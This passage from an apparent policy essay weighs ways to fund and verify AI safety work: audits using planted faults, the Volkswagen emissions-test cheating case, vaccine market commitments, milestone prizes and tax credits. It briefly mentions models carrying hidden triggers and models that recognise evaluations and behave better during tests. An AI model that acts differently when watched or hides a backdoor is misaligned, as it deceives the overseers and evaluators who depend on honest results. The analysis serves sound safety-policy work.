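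| Interpretability-based audits | Mainly for faults that someone planted | Only in such staged cases | Unknown, because the methods are still changing | Research groups and a few companies, such as Goodfire | Delaney; Brundage and colleagues; ITPro |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Yes, as the share of marks that survive editing | Yes, with the detection software | Depends on how much editing a mark must survive | Potentially the 180 or more organisations that signed the EU's marking code | Help Net Security |

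Content marking is probably the easiest to write into a rule, because the EU could add a minimum survival rate for marks to its existing duty without choosing a method.

A regulator could test how well a developer protects its model weights by hiring a team to try to steal a dummy file of the same size. The team might get eight weeks and the access of an ordinary employee. A pass would show that the developer can resist that team, but not that it can resist a foreign intelligence service with years to prepare.

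A buyer of dangerous-capability evaluations or audits needs a way to check the people who carry them out. One way is to hide a known fault in a model and see who finds it. Delaney mentions a $50,000 competition, run by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, to find a hidden trigger they had built into a model. Judges know the correct answer when a fault is planted, but a fault that develops during ordinary training may look quite different, so an auditor who finds every planted fault could still miss a real one.

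### The test that Volkswagen recognised

Volkswagen's diesel cars show how a measurable standard can lead engineers to focus on the test itself. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's engineers began designing an engine in 2006 to meet stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides, which are harmful exhaust gases. When they realised they couldn't meet the limits and still attract enough American buyers, they decided to cheat on the emissions tests.

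The official test put a car on rollers and ran it through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the sequence and turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

When parts began to fail in 2012, Volkswagen's engineers suspected the extra strain of running in test mode. In 2014 they made cars start in road mode and switch to test mode only after recognising a test, which they detected more reliably by using the angle of the steering wheel. Volkswagen told regulators and customers that the software update would improve durability and emissions.

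Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The university's emissions centre received only about $69,000 for the project and said in a presentation that luck played a major role in the discovery (CAFEE, 2019). Volkswagen then misled regulators for more than 18 months.

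The company's US penalties and settlements came to about $20 billion, or $34,000 per car. The threat of a large penalty had not deterred its managers, probably because they didn't expect to get caught.

In 1998 seven makers of truck engines had already settled similar charges for more than $1 billion, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. But the Environmental Protection Agency did not announce routine screening for software that cheats emissions tests until September 2015, a week after it accused Volkswagen (EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). Volkswagen's settlement also required it to test its cars on the road with the kind of portable equipment that had exposed the cheating.

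Some AI models can recognise when they are being evaluated, so a model could behave better during a test than in ordinary use even if no engineer intended it to.

Anthropic got its refusal figure by running its classifier on real conversations without letting it block them. This method works for false alarms, which are easy to find in ordinary use. It works less well for missed attacks, because they are rare and nobody has a list of them.

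A testing body could show suppliers what they have to achieve by publishing the scoring rules and a practice set, while keeping secret the new questions of the same kind that it uses in the real test. It would have to work quickly, since a test as slow as an Orange Book evaluation would probably finish after the developer had replaced the model.

### Paying only for success

A research grant pays for work whether or not it succeeds, while payment for results depends on the work meeting a standard. One form, the advance market commitment, is a promise to pay for each unit of a future product that buyers use. A milestone payment is a fixed sum for reaching a stated level of performance, and a prize usually goes to the best entry or the first to succeed.

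A supplier might think it has a 50 percent chance of developing a reliable audit for hidden behaviour. If it succeeds, it expects four developers to adopt the audit, each worth $50 million to the supplier after the cost of carrying it out:

0.5 × 4 × $50 million = $100 million

The supplier invests if its research will cost less than $100 million, so it goes ahead at $80 million. But if two of the four developers build their own version of the audit, the supplier's expected income falls to $50 million and it drops the project, leaving the other two developers with no audit to buy.

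Just threatening to build their own versions helps developers push the price down. Once the supplier has spent $80 million on research, it is better off accepting a low price than selling nothing. If all four developers bargained the price down to $15 million, the supplier could expect only $30 million. A supplier that foresees this won't start the research. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*, and it is likely to be severe in a market with so few buyers.

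With two customers left, a funder could rescue the project by promising the supplier a further $60 million if it succeeds. That promise has an expected value of $30 million, which brings expected income back to $80 million, and any larger promise would make the investment worthwhile. A grant of $30 million would help just as much, but the funder would lose the money if the research failed.

Payment for results also discourages weak applicants. A supplier that privately estimated its chance of success at 10 percent would expect to earn only $16 million, including the funder's promised payment, so it would stay out, though it might still apply for a grant.

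A small company may be unable to risk $80 million on a 50% chance of success, so Delaney suggests combining prizes with grants. If a funder wants all four developers to use an audit, it should pay for any version that passes the test, including one that a developer built itself.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The best-known advance market commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The World Health Organization estimated that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who helped design the commitment, describe how it worked in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020).

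In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to a vaccine scheme that began in 2009 under Gavi, an international organisation that helps poorer countries get vaccines. Manufacturers competed for ten-year contracts with a maximum price of $3.50 a dose. They also received a share of the $1.5 billion in proportion to how much of the expected yearly need of 200 million doses they promised to supply.

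Pfizer and GSK each initially promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 percent of the need, which entitled each to $225 million. The fund paid this as an extra $3.50 on early doses, so the manufacturer received $7 a dose until its share ran out. At $3.50 a dose, $225 million covers about 64 million doses, or 21 percent of the 300 million due over ten years. Tying the money to promised supply mattered because, with a simple subsidy per dose, a manufacturer with a small factory could have slowly collected the whole fund.

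By 2016 the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries. By 2020 more than 150 million children had received it, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. The maximum price had fallen to $2.90 a dose, while US health authorities were paying $137.

Nobody knows how many of the vaccine's achievements the commitment caused. Kremer and colleagues admit they have no valid way to tell what would have happened without it. Their best comparison is with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. Use of the pneumococcal vaccine in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer babies would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. But countries may have wanted the pneumococcal vaccine more, and *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews of the paper, calls for further checks on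 its estimates.

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity that campaigns for cheaper medicines, is much more critical. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, so the obstacle for poor countries was its price. About 82 percent of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK, the only manufacturers until December 2019. Supply still fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries.

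Kremer and colleagues reply that paying too little would have been a worse mistake than paying too much. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 even if there was only a 4 percent risk that manufacturers would refuse the lower price. They concede that at least one of the two manufacturers would probably have accepted less, since both stayed when the price fell to $2.90.

A second evaluation for Gavi, completed in 2021, supports parts of both accounts. It found little price competition and no evidence that the commitment sped up research on vaccines already in development. But the commitment increased supply by making manufacturers more confident of sales, and it encouraged them to develop multi-dose vials, which lowered costs. The evaluation concluded that the commitment had probably raised vaccination rates, although demand might have been high anyway.

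The case is therefore better evidence that a commitment can spread a working product than that it can produce a new one, which is encouraging for safety techniques that already work. But poor countries wanted the vaccine and needed help paying for it, whereas a frontier developer may not want an audit it can afford. A subsidy to the supplier doesn't compensate the developer for a delayed release. If the audit delayed the invented developer's release by a week, postponing $96 million of revenue, the developer might decline it even if it were free.

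The vaccine scheme also required countries to pay part of the price. Kremer and colleagues think this is most useful for products that are far from ready, because it stops a funder from buying something that meets the specification but nobody wants. Asking developers to pay part of the price of an audit would be a similar check, though a developer might refuse a good audit because it expected unfavorable findings.

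### Milestone payments for safe AI

Rehse, Valet and Walter (2024), in *Safe AI Made in the EU*, a proposal from the German economic research institute ZEW, would have the EU reward AI developers for reaching safety milestones. The scheme would work like this:

1. A board of experts advises on the milestones, the tests and the rewards.
2. Firms, universities and other institutions register to compete.
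3. The first to produce a model that reaches the milestone receives a reward fixed in advance.
4. The others can compete for the next milestone, which is harder and pays more.

Each milestone would combine two tests. In the first, several teams would try to make the model misbehave, and others would check the findings. The second would measure how useful the model is, perhaps through public comparisons in which people judge answers without knowing which model wrote them. Without the second test, a developer could win with a model that refuses every request.

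Under *Goodhart's law*, a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. If a test only checked whether a model avoided certain words, for example, developers could remove those words and leave the dangerous content. Rehse and colleagues recognize this problem and expect a varied group of testers to be harder to game than a fixed list of questions.

Their example of a milestone is factual accuracy, which competition already rewards. Public money would do more if it rewarded resistance to misuse.

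The proposal suggests asking developers how large a reward they would need, rather than naming a sum. Developers asked only for that figure would exaggerate it, so the survey would also ask how much they would pay for AI chips. The organisers would then offer each developer chips at the price named by another developer that had asked for a similar reward. Developers with expensive plans probably value chips more, so a developer that exaggerated its needs would be offered chips at a higher price.

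This may fail when the reward is large and there are few developers. Suppose exaggerating makes a developer pay an extra €15,000 for each of 1,000 chips, or €15 million, but raises the reward by €50 million. With a 40 percent chance of winning, the developer expects an extra €20 million in reward, which is more than the extra €15 million it pays, so it exaggerates. Rehse and colleagues acknowledge that developers might also agree to push rewards up.

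Paying only the first winner also doesn't close the other developers' adoption gaps. The proposal allows the EU to require the winner to publish its model so that others could copy the technique, but a frontier developer probably wouldn't give away a model worth billions of dollars for an ordinary-sized reward. A separate payment for each developer that adopts the winning technique would cost more but would reach the developers that didn't win.

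### Tax credits and catalytic regulation

Arbel uses the term *catalytic regulation* for policies that reward safety instead of punishing its absence. Arbel and the tax scholar Mirit Eyal-Cohen have proposed a tax credit for AI safety research. Their *Racing to Safety* also proposes giving incentives to customers who buy secure AI products, and taking tax benefits back from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work.

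Arbel's model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave American drug companies a tax credit for research on rare diseases. Hundreds of drugs for these diseases won approval in the following decades. Drug companies already had plenty of money, and the credit changed what they spent it on. Arbel thinks frontier developers are in a similar position, and cites OpenAI, which promised 20 percent of its computing power to a safety team but gave it only 1 or 2 percent.

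The comparison is weaker for checking the work. The law can define a rare disease mostly by its number of patients, and a regulator decides whether each drug works. AI safety research has no comparably simple definition and no regulator to judge its results. Arbel notes that models often score better on safety tests because they are more capable, so a company could present ordinary progress as safety work, but argues that developers already have strong reasons to invest in capability and wouldn't put much effort into misusing a modest credit. However, relabelling work they already planned to do takes little effort.

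*AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25 percent tax credit. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on security research than in the previous year, publish its findings except where that would be dangerous, and maintain a public safety policy. Qualifying research would include work on bias and data privacy as well as protection against attacks. The credit would expire after ten years.

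If the invented developer's audit qualified, the credit would be worth $25 million and would reduce the adoption gap from $60 million to $35 million. The credit might help only in the first year, because a developer that kept spending $100 million would no longer be increasing its spending. In a separate worked example, ARI calculates a $10 million credit on $40 million of research but describes it as tax-free income, which would save the company only $2.1 million at the 21 percent federal rate.

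A research credit also pays for spending regardless of what the research achieves. Arbel's credit for customers would come closer to paying for results. Businesses might get back 10 percent of what they spend on AI services that have a safety certificate. If this applied to half the invented developer's sales, it would cost the government $2.5 billion a year. That is more than 40 times the developer's adoption gap, so the developer would have a strong reason to get the certificate by the cheapest means, and the scheme would need an unusually good test.

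Arbel also suggests a presidential medal and a public ranking of safety achievements, arguing that prestige is hard to fake. As evidence that recognition works, Arbel cites a federal programme for safe workplaces whose members have injury rates about half their industries' averages, but safer companies may be more likely to join. A public ranking also needs scores, so developers could aim for the score just as they would for a prize.

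### Should funders pay for what they can measure now?

Rehse and colleagues argue that an imperfect measure of safety is good enough to start with, because investors have put billions of dollars into AI based on imperfect measures of capability. But customers soon notice when a model that scored well is useless for their work, and investors can then correct their mistake. A safeguard against a rare catastrophe may look adequate for years, so a flaw in the test can go unnoticed until the catastrophe happens.

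Paying for what can be measured now would still buy something useful. Misuse classifiers and content marking produce results that can be counted, and both can improve while research on harder problems continues. Paying for them would also give testing organisations the regular work and experience they would need before judging anything more difficult.

Paying for measurable results could draw people away from problems without a clear measure. Delaney warns that a prize can do this even when its rules are good. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), a funder's research agenda, states that there is still no scientific understanding of what makes AI systems trustworthy. If 20 of a developer's 50 safety researchers moved from that question to raising a classifier's score, the developer could win a payment but know less about whether its next model was safe. The harm would be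 smaller if the developer could hire ordinary software engineers for the work, which seems more likely for classifiers than for interpretability.

Politics may also push funders toward products that are nearly finished. Kremer and colleagues observe that companies with such products lobby harder than researchers with an early idea, and that politicians prefer results before they leave office. They suggest launching several commitments at once, some for products that are almost ready and others for distant goals. A funder could protect the distant goals with a separate budget, as some states did for solar power within their renewable energy standards. But for goals that nobody can yet specify, a grant is safer than a prize with bad rules.

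Some of those grants might be best spent on research into better tests. In the opening example, the reward for each developer must be $157 million if a superficial audit passes the test 60 percent of the time, but only $65 million if it passes 10 percent of the time. With five developers, the better test would save about $460 million, so a $100 million research programme would be worth funding even with a one in four chance of producing it.
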